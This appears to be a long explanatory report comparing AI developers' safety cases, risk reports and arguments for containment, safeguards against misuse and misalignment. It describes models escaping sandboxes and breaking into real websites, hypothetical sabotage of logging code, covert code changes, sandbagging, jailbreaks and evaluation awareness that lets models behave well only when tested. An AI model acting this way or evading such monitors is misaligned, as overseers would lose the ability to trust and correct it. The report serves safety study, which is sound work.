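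Alignment training is meant to keep the model from learning bad behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work, and a model can sometimes get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. OpenAI recommends that developers review training data with AI agents and by hand, and adjust graders to penalise such exploits. It also wants developers to track evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and to decide what level of awareness should block further progress. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

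Containment limits the damage if the model misbehaves anyway. Developers run the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and use versions of the model from the training run itself to look for ways to escape it. Monitoring is a backup in case containment also fails. The Indian Express describes a live system that would alert a staff member and automatically pause the run before harm occurs. Developers would also keep unalterable records of the agents' activity so that investigators could later find out what happened.

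OpenAI's operational guidelines concern the people who approve a run. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, they include dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine a project has failed and explain why. These dissents could supply what safety engineers call defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, or the step from evidence to claim, might be wrong. For example, if a staff member writes that the run includes a kind of task that is new to the monitor, whoever wrote the safety case has to answer that objection or change the plan. If the objection were only raised in a meeting, it could easily be forgotten.

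The guidelines name the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist as approvers, so investigators would know who had accepted the risk. But all three work for the company that wants the run to succeed, and two of them are responsible for its research. thezvi would also give the board and technical staff a say, to avoid concentrating decisions at one level of management.

OpenAI's guidelines look more like a good list of practices than a template for an argument. A developer could follow all of them without explaining why, together, they make a particular run safe enough. thezvi thinks full compliance would be far better than the present situation but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. thezvi also objects that the guidelines don't seem to count a model's attempt to cause harm as an incident if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. That omission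 matters for a safety case because a blocked escape is evidence both that containment worked and that alignment training failed.

### What OpenAI has put into force

Seven weeks later, on 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's current practice, listing them among the "new processes" it had introduced. OpenAI also wrote that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In the same month, it announced outside assessments of its models, which it described as "complementing our safety cases" (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

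OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In the research stage, it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet be confident that the model is aligned. As the model gains wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important. OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It also monitors all internal deployments that use tools. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. For Astra, OpenAI had already made an alignment evaluation mandatory before broader internal deployment.

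These reviews fill some of the gaps in the Preparedness Framework, because a model needs one before employees start using it for practical work. But OpenAI's language is firmer about the reviews than about safety cases. It says a model needs a review to advance, while it mentions safety cases as an example of a new process. It also says its decisions "may be reviewed" with the SAG, which is responsible under the Preparedness Framework for deciding whether a deployment's safeguards are sufficient. If OpenAI means the new wording literally, some decisions to advance a model may never reach the SAG.

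### Can a safety case come before training?

Buhl and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training, as well as to deploy. This is difficult to do before training because the finished model doesn't exist yet. Before an RL run, the developer can at least test an earlier version of the model, but it then has to explain in the safety case how far those results will still hold as training changes the model.

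Suppose a developer plans to train a model with RL for forty days. In tests, the current version fails in all 500 attempts to break out of the sandbox. Earlier runs suggest that ten days of training will make the model slightly better at such tasks. Staff have also attacked the sandbox with a specialised hacking model, much stronger than they expect the new model to be by day ten, and the sandbox held. This evidence could support the claim that the model will stay inside the sandbox for the first ten days.

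It can't support the same claim for all forty days. By day thirty, the new model might be better at hacking than anything the staff have used against the sandbox. They would have to pause on day ten, test the latest version and revise the case before continuing. If the model improved twice as fast as they had predicted, they would have to stop sooner. OpenAI's proposal to require documentation before "continuing" a run could fit this step-by-step approval, although a developer that wrote one document only at the start would miss most of the benefit.

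Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is harder to assess because there is no version of the new model to test at the start. The developer would have to argue from smaller models, forecasts and the security of its computers. But a model that is only predicting training text isn't yet using tools, so it has fewer ways to do damage then. For now, the reason for a safety case is stronger in reinforcement learning, where models act in computing environments and, as OpenAI found, sometimes outside them.

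Repeated reviews would also slow a developer down. OpenAI has said that its September pause hurt its competitive position. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a proposal by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, to require all developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. Common rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and want the first threshold to prioritize keeping models easy to monitor. The proposal would tie the duty to a model's general ability rather than to a particular training run.

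### Anthropic's move to risk reports

Anthropic used to require something very close to a safety case once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the May 2025 version of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, Anthropic committed to "develop an affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

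"Affirmative" means that the developer has the burden of proof. If testers spend a month looking for signs that a model is secretly sabotaging research and find none, the developer can truthfully report that it has no evidence of sabotage. An affirmative case would also have to explain why the testers would probably have found any sabotage, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Google requires the same of a safety case, but Anthropic limited its requirement to misalignment.

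Anthropic also used Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its two reports parallel Anthropic's. In the spring of 2025, the two companies therefore had similar rules for most kinds of dangerous models, but Anthropic also had to argue its case for models that could automate research.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect in February 2026 and is built around risk reports, which are Anthropic's published assessments of the risks from its models and the measures against them. A risk report can contain arguments as strong as those in a safety case, but it doesn't have to conclude, as a safety case does, that the risks are acceptable. An honest and thorough report could find a risk to be uncomfortably high.

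Anthropic plans to check a representative sample of its later-stage training data and rewards against Claude's Constitution, its document on how its models should behave, and to describe this process in its risk reports. To turn this description into an argument for safety, Anthropic would also need to show that the checks catch the kinds of mistakes that could lead to severe harm.

Anthropic's approach has an advantage over Google's because outsiders can read Anthropic's published risk reports and object to them, while Google can keep its safety cases private. However, Anthropic's reports cover its models more broadly and are less closely tied to a single release.

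### Other developers

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all set capability thresholds, according to METR's undated comparison of company policies. xAI relies more heavily than most developers on quantitative benchmarks to assess its models. A numerical limit is useful because outsiders with the same test questions can check whether a model meets it, and managers can't easily reinterpret it under pressure to release the model. For example, a developer might promise that its model will answer fewer than 5% of a set of dangerous questions.

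But a benchmark score can't replace a safety case, because someone still has to argue that 5% is low enough. An attacker who gets one useful answer in twenty may ask twenty times. Any of these companies' policies can leave the same argument missing if the developer has to apply mitigations but doesn't have to explain why they are sufficient.

The table compares the documents the developers use. It lists OpenAI's guidelines and current practice separately from the Preparedness Framework because they have a different status.

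| Developer and policy | Document | When the duty arises | Before which step | Must it argue that the risk is acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | Residual risk assessment and safety case | Model reaches a CCL | External deployment; for ML R&D CCLs, also high-risk internal deployment | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Capabilities Report | Every covered model | Deployment | No; it records test results |
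| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Safeguards Report | High or Critical | Deployment; at Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development | Partly; it assesses residual risk, and the SAG decides whether safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI, training guidelines (September 2026) | Structured documentation, ideally a safety case | Any frontier RL run | Continuing the run | Ideally, but the guidelines aren't binding |
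| OpenAI, stated practice (November 2026) | Safety review; safety cases among the new processes | Frontier models at each stage | Moving to internal or external deployment | OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient |
| Anthropic, policy of May 2025 | Affirmative case on misalignment | Model can automate an entry-level researcher's work | Due once the model reaches the threshold | Yes |
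| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | Published risk report | Covers Anthropic's models broadly | Less closely tied to a single release | No; it assesses the risk, whatever the conclusion |
| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | Policies with capability thresholds | Thresholds differ by company | Differs by company | No common requirement |
| xAI | Policy with a strong emphasis on benchmarks | Capability thresholds | Set by xAI's own policy | Benchmark results alone don't supply the argument |

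## What can a developer argue once a model could help people cause severe harm?

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make that a risk is acceptable into four families, and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if anyone could download it and strip away its restrictions. The diamond is safe because the robber is an infant. In a control argument, the developer claims that restrictions stop a capable model from causing harm, as jail stops the robber from stealing. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm but claims that it reliably behaves as intended, for example by refusing dangerous requests however users phrase them. This corresponds to a robber who could steal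 the diamond but doesn't. In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers whose judgement about safety is at least as good as that of human experts, much as an owner might rely on the head of a security firm to vouch that the diamond is safe.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues expected developers to move through the families in this order as models became more powerful. In 2024 they considered AI systems far from credible enough to act as advisers, and a developer that wants to defer to an adviser must first show that the adviser is trustworthy. This is hard because testers see only a sample of what users will try. Users may together put more effort into finding jailbreaks than the testers did, and inputs too rare to appear in testing may still appear in use. According to Feakins and colleagues, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute built their safety case templates directly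 on these families.

### Why inability stops working at a CCL

Inability is the simplest of these arguments, and in 2024 developers mostly relied on it. Google still relies on it for models below Cyber uplift level 1, so its staff don't need to know how good those models' safeguards are.

Suppose a successor reaches the level a year later. By Google's definition, the new model can add to severe harm, so the company can't argue that it lacks that ability. Whether the release is safe enough now depends on the safeguards, who gets access and how attackers respond. The capability tests didn't measure any of these.

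After a model crosses a threshold, its developer can still argue inability, but in fewer cases. A model at a cyber level may still be too weak to help with biological weapons, and OpenAI could argue that a model at its High level is not yet Critical. These arguments are becoming harder to make. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biochemical misuse, and developers are distributing them with safeguards that attackers can consistently get around. A benchmark score doesn't prove that a model has reached a CCL, but a score above expert level makes it harder to argue that the model hasn't.

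### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks step by step. It starts with risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person with some technical knowledge but no expertise who finds and exploits vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models, because an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The AI model counts as helping if the non-expert using it performs as well as the next tier of attacker, a cybersecurity apprentice.

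Nobody can safely test this on a real power grid, so the developer uses proxy tasks. The template has one set of tasks for discovering vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them. Both consist of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The developer also needs to know how well people do without the model. Suppose non-experts with only internet search solve 10% of the tasks and apprentices solve 35%. If non-experts with the model solve 14%, the model has helped them a little but hasn't raised them to the apprentices' level, so the claim of inability holds.

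The developer then has to show that the tasks resemble the real attack and that the testers drew out what the model can do. The second is difficult to show. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, cites work that improved a model's results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with techniques such as giving it tools and letting it reason step by step. It also acknowledges that testers can always find some further improvement, so there is no obvious point to stop.

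Goemans and colleagues list defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be wrong, alongside the claims. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer may miss a risk model. State attackers may have better training data than the evaluators and get better performance from the same model. Outside reviewers and cautious thresholds can reduce these problems. A misaligned model might also underperform on purpose, although Goemans and colleagues thought that 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of this.

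Developers can't write tests for kinds of cyberattack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues found that this part of the template has evidence but no argument connecting it to the claim. Safety here depends on the developer noticing an attack and reacting in time, so this part isn't an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm may occur before the developer can react, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

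If non-experts using the next model solve 40% of the tasks, the claim of inability is false, and the template has no other argument to replace it. The developer can still use the test results because they help to show how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, which is where an argument for release would have to start.

### A safety case built on safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with researchers at the AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical developer that offers an AI assistant through its own servers. Capability tests have shown that the assistant could meaningfully help people cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore tries to show that the assistant with its safeguards is about as safe as a weaker model would be without any.

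The top-level claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't add more than a threshold amount of expected harm, which the developer calls T. Harm could mean deaths per year or financial damage. The developer divides this into three claims:

1. The assistant can push the risk above T only by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
2. While the safeguards and the company's procedures are in place, the risk along that pathway stays below T.
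3. The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for the whole deployment.

The claim about a single pathway is an inability argument within the larger case, because the developer has to show that the assistant can't add much risk in any other way. It also depends on a narrow threat model. A novice is defined as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Google's CBRN level covers attackers with low to medium resources, so a case at that level would probably have to include some better-funded groups. As models improve, they may start to help experts too, and the developer would then need a new case even if the safeguards worked as well as before.

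The developer in the example uses several layers of safeguards. It trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, and separate classifiers check each request and each answer. Users have to prove their identity, which makes it harder to return after a ban, and the developer reports the worst cases to the police. It also pays people who report jailbreaks and updates its models every 24 hours to resist known jailbreaks.

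To find out how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, threat experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the pathway. They keep the requests from the staff who build the safeguards, so that nobody can tailor the safeguards to the test. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the assistant without safeguards). The result for each red-teamer is a curve of requests answered against time spent.

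These curves are only useful if the red-teamers are really trying and are at least as skilled and well equipped as the novices they stand in for. Clymer and Weinbaum's developer pays them for getting past the safeguards and doesn't let them own shares in the company, since shareholders would profit from a release. It tells them when it would have banned their accounts, since actual bans would interrupt the test, and adds the time they would have lost, which it estimates separately. The developer must also argue that the assistant behaves the same way in the test as it will in use.

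Safeguards on real models may not do well enough in such a test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers have made their models harder to jailbreak, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. It also describes fundamental limits on protecting and monitoring models whose weights are public. Most of the safeguards in the example would be useless for such a model, because anyone could run it without the classifiers, identity checks or bans.

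### From effort to risk

Suppose the red team needs an extra day to get each answer. Whether that is enough protection depends on how long real attackers would keep going. Clymer and Weinbaum's example handles this with what they call an uplift model, which estimates the yearly risk R as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of time attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers, from those who give up after two weeks to those who persist for a year. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for one with the assistant and its safeguards. The difference is the uplift, which has to stay below T.

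In the calculation, safeguards delay the attacker. An attacker who can make Q requests a day to an unrestricted assistant needs r/Q days to make r requests. Getting past the safeguards adds E(r) days, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after r/Q + E(r) days.

In an imaginary attack, the attacker needs 60 answers from an AI assistant and can use two a day. With an unrestricted assistant, the attack takes 30 days. If safeguards add an extra day for each answer, it takes 90. If half of all attackers would keep going for 30 days but only 5% for 90, and the answers are worthless until the attacker has all 60, the safeguards have stopped 90% of the uplift.

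Clymer and Weinbaum admit that some of their model's assumptions are false, but they believe a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. For example, they assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not the assistant has safeguards. A real attacker might skip the requests that take longest and find those answers elsewhere, so the developer would need experts to check that the estimate still doesn't understate the risk.

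### What happens after release

Many more people will look for jailbreaks after release than before. One of them may publish a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the assistant answer as if it had no safeguards. The developer in the example therefore commits to three policies. It won't release the assistant if the estimated risk is above T. It keeps the red team working for as long as the assistant is available, and feeds the new results into the uplift model. If the risk is on course to exceed T, the developer corrects the problem within one month, by restricting access if necessary.

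Clymer and colleagues call the choice of one month arbitrary, but they show how a developer could check it. They simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In this run, which used illustrative inputs, the risk rose quickly and then leveled off at a higher rate. It took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that reacted within one month would have had time to spare.

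That margin exists only because the imagined attack is slow. If an attacker could cause severe harm within a few days of getting access, one month would be too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. Some cyberattacks could be this fast, since the hypothetical cyber model described earlier needed only a weekend to find a serious flaw. Google's framework sets no deadline for correcting a deployment, so if a Google safety case relied on quick repairs, its writers would have to set one and show that it was short enough.

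The case also depends on the developer keeping its promises, because much of the evidence that the safeguards will stay in place is its own commitment to its procedures. If a jailbreak appears during a successful product launch, the developer itself has to decide whether to cut off paying customers. A reviewer would have more reason to trust the commitment if the developer had practised a shutdown and named someone with the authority to order one.

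### A calculation with 200 attempts a year

A simpler version of the uplift model, with hypothetical figures, shows how much each input affects the result. Suppose 200 people a year make a serious attempt to cause one kind of severe harm, and 1% of them succeed without the AI model's help. If they can use the model and it has no safeguards, 3% succeed.

| Situation | Success rate | Successes per year | Added by the model |
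|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1% | 2 | None |
| Model without safeguards | 3% | 6 | 4 |
| Safeguards stop 90% of the uplift | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Safeguards stop 95% of the uplift | 1.1% | 2.2 | 0.2 |

An average of 0.2 added successes a year means one extra successful attack every five years, and 0.4 means one every two and a half. A drop from 95% to 90% doubles the added harm, because 10% of the uplift gets through instead of 5%.

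The calculation leaves out the two attacks a year that would have happened anyway. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often infer safety by comparing a system with a baseline, and that this weakens the logical foundation of a safety case. If the baseline here included a rival's unprotected model that already raised the success rate to 3%, the added harm would be zero.

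The inputs also differ in how much anyone knows about them:

| Input | Source | Measured or guessed? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts (200) | Threat experts | Guessed |
| Success rate without the model (1%) | Threat experts | Guessed |
| Success rate with the unrestricted model (3%) | Experts, using capability tests | Partly measured, on proxy tasks |
| Delay caused by the safeguards | Red team | Measured, for the red team |
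| How long attackers persist | Threat experts | Guessed |
| Damage from each success | Threat experts | Guessed |

The 95% figure combines a measured delay with a guess about how many attackers would persist through it. In the example with 60 answers, the safeguards stopped 90% of the uplift, assuming 5% of attackers would persist for 90 days. If only 2.5% would persist, the same safeguards would stop 95%. The estimate can therefore be 0.4 or 0.2 added attacks a year depending on the share of attackers who would persist, which no red team can measure.

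The uplift model's assumption that the number of attempts is fixed could matter more, because a capable assistant might lead more people to try. With another 100 attempts, there would be 300 in total, and a success rate of 1.1% would give 3.3 successes. That is 1.3 more than without the assistant, over six times the 0.2 in the table, even though the safeguards still stop 95% of the uplift for each attempt.

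A developer could respond by making every guess pessimistic, though this can greatly inflate the result. If it doubles its estimates of the number of attempts, the uplift and the share of the uplift that gets past the safeguards, the expected number of added attacks becomes eight times higher, at 1.6 a year. Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations this cautious would "cry wolf" and burden companies for no good reason.

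Goemans and colleagues avoided the problem by using a qualitative limit, because they thought that connecting test results to a numerical one would suggest more rigour than anyone could yet achieve. Clymer and colleagues describe their own numerical model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but consider it generally more helpful than no model. The calculation above supports both views. Nobody should trust the figure of 0.2, but a reviewer can use the calculation to see which guesses to question first. In a purely verbal argument, the reviewer could easily miss the assumption that the number of attempts stays fixed.

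It also allows comparisons with measures other than safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions making society more resilient, for instance by hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. If better defences halved both success rates, to 0.5% and 1.5%, the unprotected model would add two successes a year instead of four, and safeguards that stop 95% of the uplift would cut that to 0.1 a year. A developer could count on this only if the infrastructure's operators had strengthened its defences.

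Even with perfect inputs, the decision to release the model depends on how much risk is acceptable. If the limit is 0.3 added attacks a year, the developer could release the model with the 95% safeguards but not with the 90% ones. If the limit is 0.1, neither set of safeguards would be enough. The severity of an attack matters too, since 0.2 attacks a year means two expected deaths a year if each attack kills ten people, and 2,000 if each kills 10,000.

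Clymer and colleagues (2024) give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a whole deployment, and recommend lower limits for worse outcomes. If every successful attack counts as a catastrophe and the deployment lasts a year, 0.2 added attacks mean about an 18% chance of at least one. To reduce that to 0.1%, the safeguards would have to stop about 99.975% of the uplift. Google's framework sets no such limit, so its reviewers would have to decide whether one extra attack every five years is too many.

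## How can a developer argue that the model itself will not cause severe harm?

When the concern is that a model will act against its developer's intentions, the safety case has to address the model's own behaviour, since the model could cause harm without any outsider trying to misuse it. This is harder to test than misuse because a model may behave well in tests and differently afterwards. A model could also cause harm without being on sale, because employees of AI companies already use models to write code, run experiments and check other models' work.

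Suppose an engineer asks a model to tidy up the software that records what the company's AI agents do. The model does so correctly but adds a line that discards the records of a certain kind of job. Testing whether people can get weapon designs out of the model would not reveal this behaviour. Anthropic calls such acts sabotage. Its main concern is that a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research.

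The simplest argument is again that the model is incapable of causing such harm. Google DeepMind's framework cites a 2025 paper by Phuong and colleagues, who concluded that the leading models of the time did not show worrying levels of the stealth and situational awareness they would need to undermine human control. That conclusion is hard to extend to later models because, according to thezvi, Google could not rule out in October 2026 that Gemini 4 Argon had reached various thresholds.

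### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic has published the most detailed arguments of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Its top-level claim was that the risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low, but not fully negligible. The report was a practice exercise, and no decision depended on the result, because Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 did not reach the capability threshold at which its policy required such an argument.

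Anthropic's misalignment safety case took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to the summary of a talk by its lead author, Bowman (2025), *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. It covered nine representative pathways to catastrophe in about 60 pages. Bowman said that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. He found the usual division of safety arguments into capability, alignment and control inadequate for these models, because they are too capable for a pure inability argument, but nobody can yet prove that they are aligned or that the controls on them are complete. Anthropic therefore combined several partial arguments.

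The combination gave more reassurance about long schemes than about single harmful acts. To sabotage a research programme for months, a model would have to hide its aim in thousands of conversations, and one slip could expose it. A single harmful act in an unusual situation leaves far less evidence for the developer to find.

METR, an external reviewer of the pilot, saw both redacted and unredacted drafts (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). It accepted Anthropic's risk estimate but disagreed with some of the supporting arguments and evidence. METR also warned that its review methods would not work against a developer that tried to game them.

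### The claims about Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic judged that this model was also below the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it wrote one for Opus 4.6.

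Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for that model again puts the risk at "very low but not negligible". Three of the report's general claims are about the model's goals and its ability to hide them.

| Claim | Evidence | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained by Anthropic's current methods is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Experience with earlier models; the incentives in training; the difficulty of producing such a model even on purpose | A new model may differ too much from earlier ones |
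| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Simulated scenarios, study of the model's internals, monitoring of pilot use, outside testing | Training may have taught the model to pass the tests |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Its limited reliability on complex tasks; analysis of evaluation awareness and of how realistic the tests were | Later models will be better at hiding things |

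The second claim depends on the third, because an assessment that finds no problems is weak evidence if the model could have deceived the assessors. The third claim is an inability argument, so it gets weaker as models become more capable, even if they behave just as well in tests.

Anthropic then named the factors that reduce the risk in each pathway and estimated how strong they are. A reviewer who rejects one factor can therefore see which pathway that affects.

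METR (2026) received a version with five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public one. It also used its own measurements of the model and early results from unreleased tests, so it didn't have to rely entirely on Anthropic's account. METR agreed with the overall rating but objected, among other things, that evaluation awareness could have made the alignment assessment look better than it should.

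METR was less satisfied with the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's company-wide risk report of February 2026. That section argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". It kept this verdict in an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. An inadequate argument can still have a true conclusion, but a safety case that a reviewer finds inadequate doesn't give anyone a good reason to believe its conclusion.

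### How the rating rose from very low to low

| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Low |
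| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low |

Mythos Preview was a large enough advance to weaken the first claim. Anthropic had argued that its new models would probably behave like their predecessors, which people had used widely without finding consistent defiance. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes the company as giving "less overall weight to this continuity argument" because the new model was so much more capable. Anthropic therefore had less relevant experience to argue from, which partly explains the higher risk that *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) also highlights.

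Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives more attention to how the company monitored training. Staff checked the training environments and data, and a red team tested the monitoring. Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic corrected it to say that the red team had tested only one key component of the monitoring system. The distinction matters because a monitor can flag every suspicious transcript it receives and still fail if another part of the system doesn't send it the right ones.

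The August 2026 risk report has a more formal structure. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds and calculates the expected harm from each as

R = P × H × U

where P is the probability that the misalignment exists, H is the harm it would be expected to cause if nobody intervened, and U is the share of this harm that safeguards and staff would fail to prevent. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so testers should come across it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under narrower conditions. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its parts, and disputes several of the arguments.

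| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's argument | thezvi's response |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm from the misbehaviour already seen is low | Reasonable, if only active catastrophic harm counts |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist; if it did, staff would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe | Probably unlikely, but staff who had failed to detect it would also be unlikely to prevent the harm |
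| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence; a model would probably need many attempts, and staff would catch at least one | The context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it |

Most of this depends on a further claim, that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the oversight Anthropic relies on. Anthropic's evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too.

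An example with invented numbers shows how much this dependence matters. Suppose a model without covert capabilities has a 1% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment (P), and 30% of the resulting harm would get past Anthropic's defences (U). P × U is then 0.3%. If the model does have covert capabilities, clean test results are weaker evidence about it and staff are less likely to catch it, so P might be 10% and U 90%, making P × U 9%. A reviewer who sees a one-in-ten chance of covert capabilities should use the weighted average, about 1.2%. That is about four times the first figure, and more than three quarters of it comes from the case that Anthropic thinks unlikely.

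According to thezvi, Anthropic's claims would have supported a "very low" rating, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Anthropic attributes the uncertainty to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. In some of Anthropic's own evaluations, models had unintended internet access and broke into real websites on three occasions. The company didn't notice until the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records, and thezvi asks whether it would notice sabotage either. The failure of oversight is more worrying for Anthropic's argument because the models weren't necessarily hiding anything, and hidden sabotage should be harder to find.

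Anthropic's threat model also leaves out honest mistakes, such as sloppy code. thezvi objects that much of the damage at OpenAI, including corruption of the training process, was incidental and did not require a model that set out to do harm. He also doubts that the eight listed pathways can represent all the others, because Anthropic designed its defences with those eight in mind.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Model 2 appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic has no plans to release it. A rule that applied only to external deployment would therefore not require a safety case for Model 2. The August report covers the model, but unlike earlier reports, it had no outside check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an external review but, according to thezvi, had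 not.

### What evaluation awareness does to the evidence

Much of the evidence in these reports comes from observing models in invented situations. In a 2026 post for Anthropic, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later results. Such findings show that a model can misbehave, but a safety case has to infer from good behaviour in tests that the model will behave well in use. That inference is weaker when the model can tell it is being tested.

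The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. Such figures usually come from models' written reasoning, so they miss any model that recognises a test without writing it down. Apollo and OpenAI also found that models took fewer covert actions when they knew they were being evaluated, so some of the good behaviour may have been a response to the test.

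The damage this does depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model sabotages 1% of the tasks that it does not recognise as tests, and its developer runs 1,000 tests. If the model recognises a random 20.6% of them, 794 can still reveal sabotage, and the developer should see about eight acts of it. If the model recognises 95%, only 50 can still reveal sabotage, and the developer has a 60% chance of seeing none.

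A rate of 20.6% would therefore be tolerable if recognition were random, but it probably isn't. For instance, to find out whether a model would steal its own weights, testers have to invent a situation in which it could, such as a server carelessly left open, and that may look staged. So a model could recognise only a fifth of all tests but most of those about catastrophic behaviour.

A model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. One of the two main ways developers can respond is to search for the internal activity that corresponds to this detection, suppress it and run the test again. If the model still behaves well, the result is stronger evidence that it is safe. But researchers have to find the right activity, and suppressing it may change the model in other ways.

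The other reply is to gather evidence from real use, as Anthropic does by monitoring pilots inside and outside the company. Real work can't look like a test the way an invented scenario does, and thezvi agrees that properly monitored pilot use inside the company is valuable. But real use offers few opportunities for catastrophic sabotage, and the monitor has to recognise any that the model takes. A month of ordinary programming is little evidence of what a model would do with access to its successor's weights.

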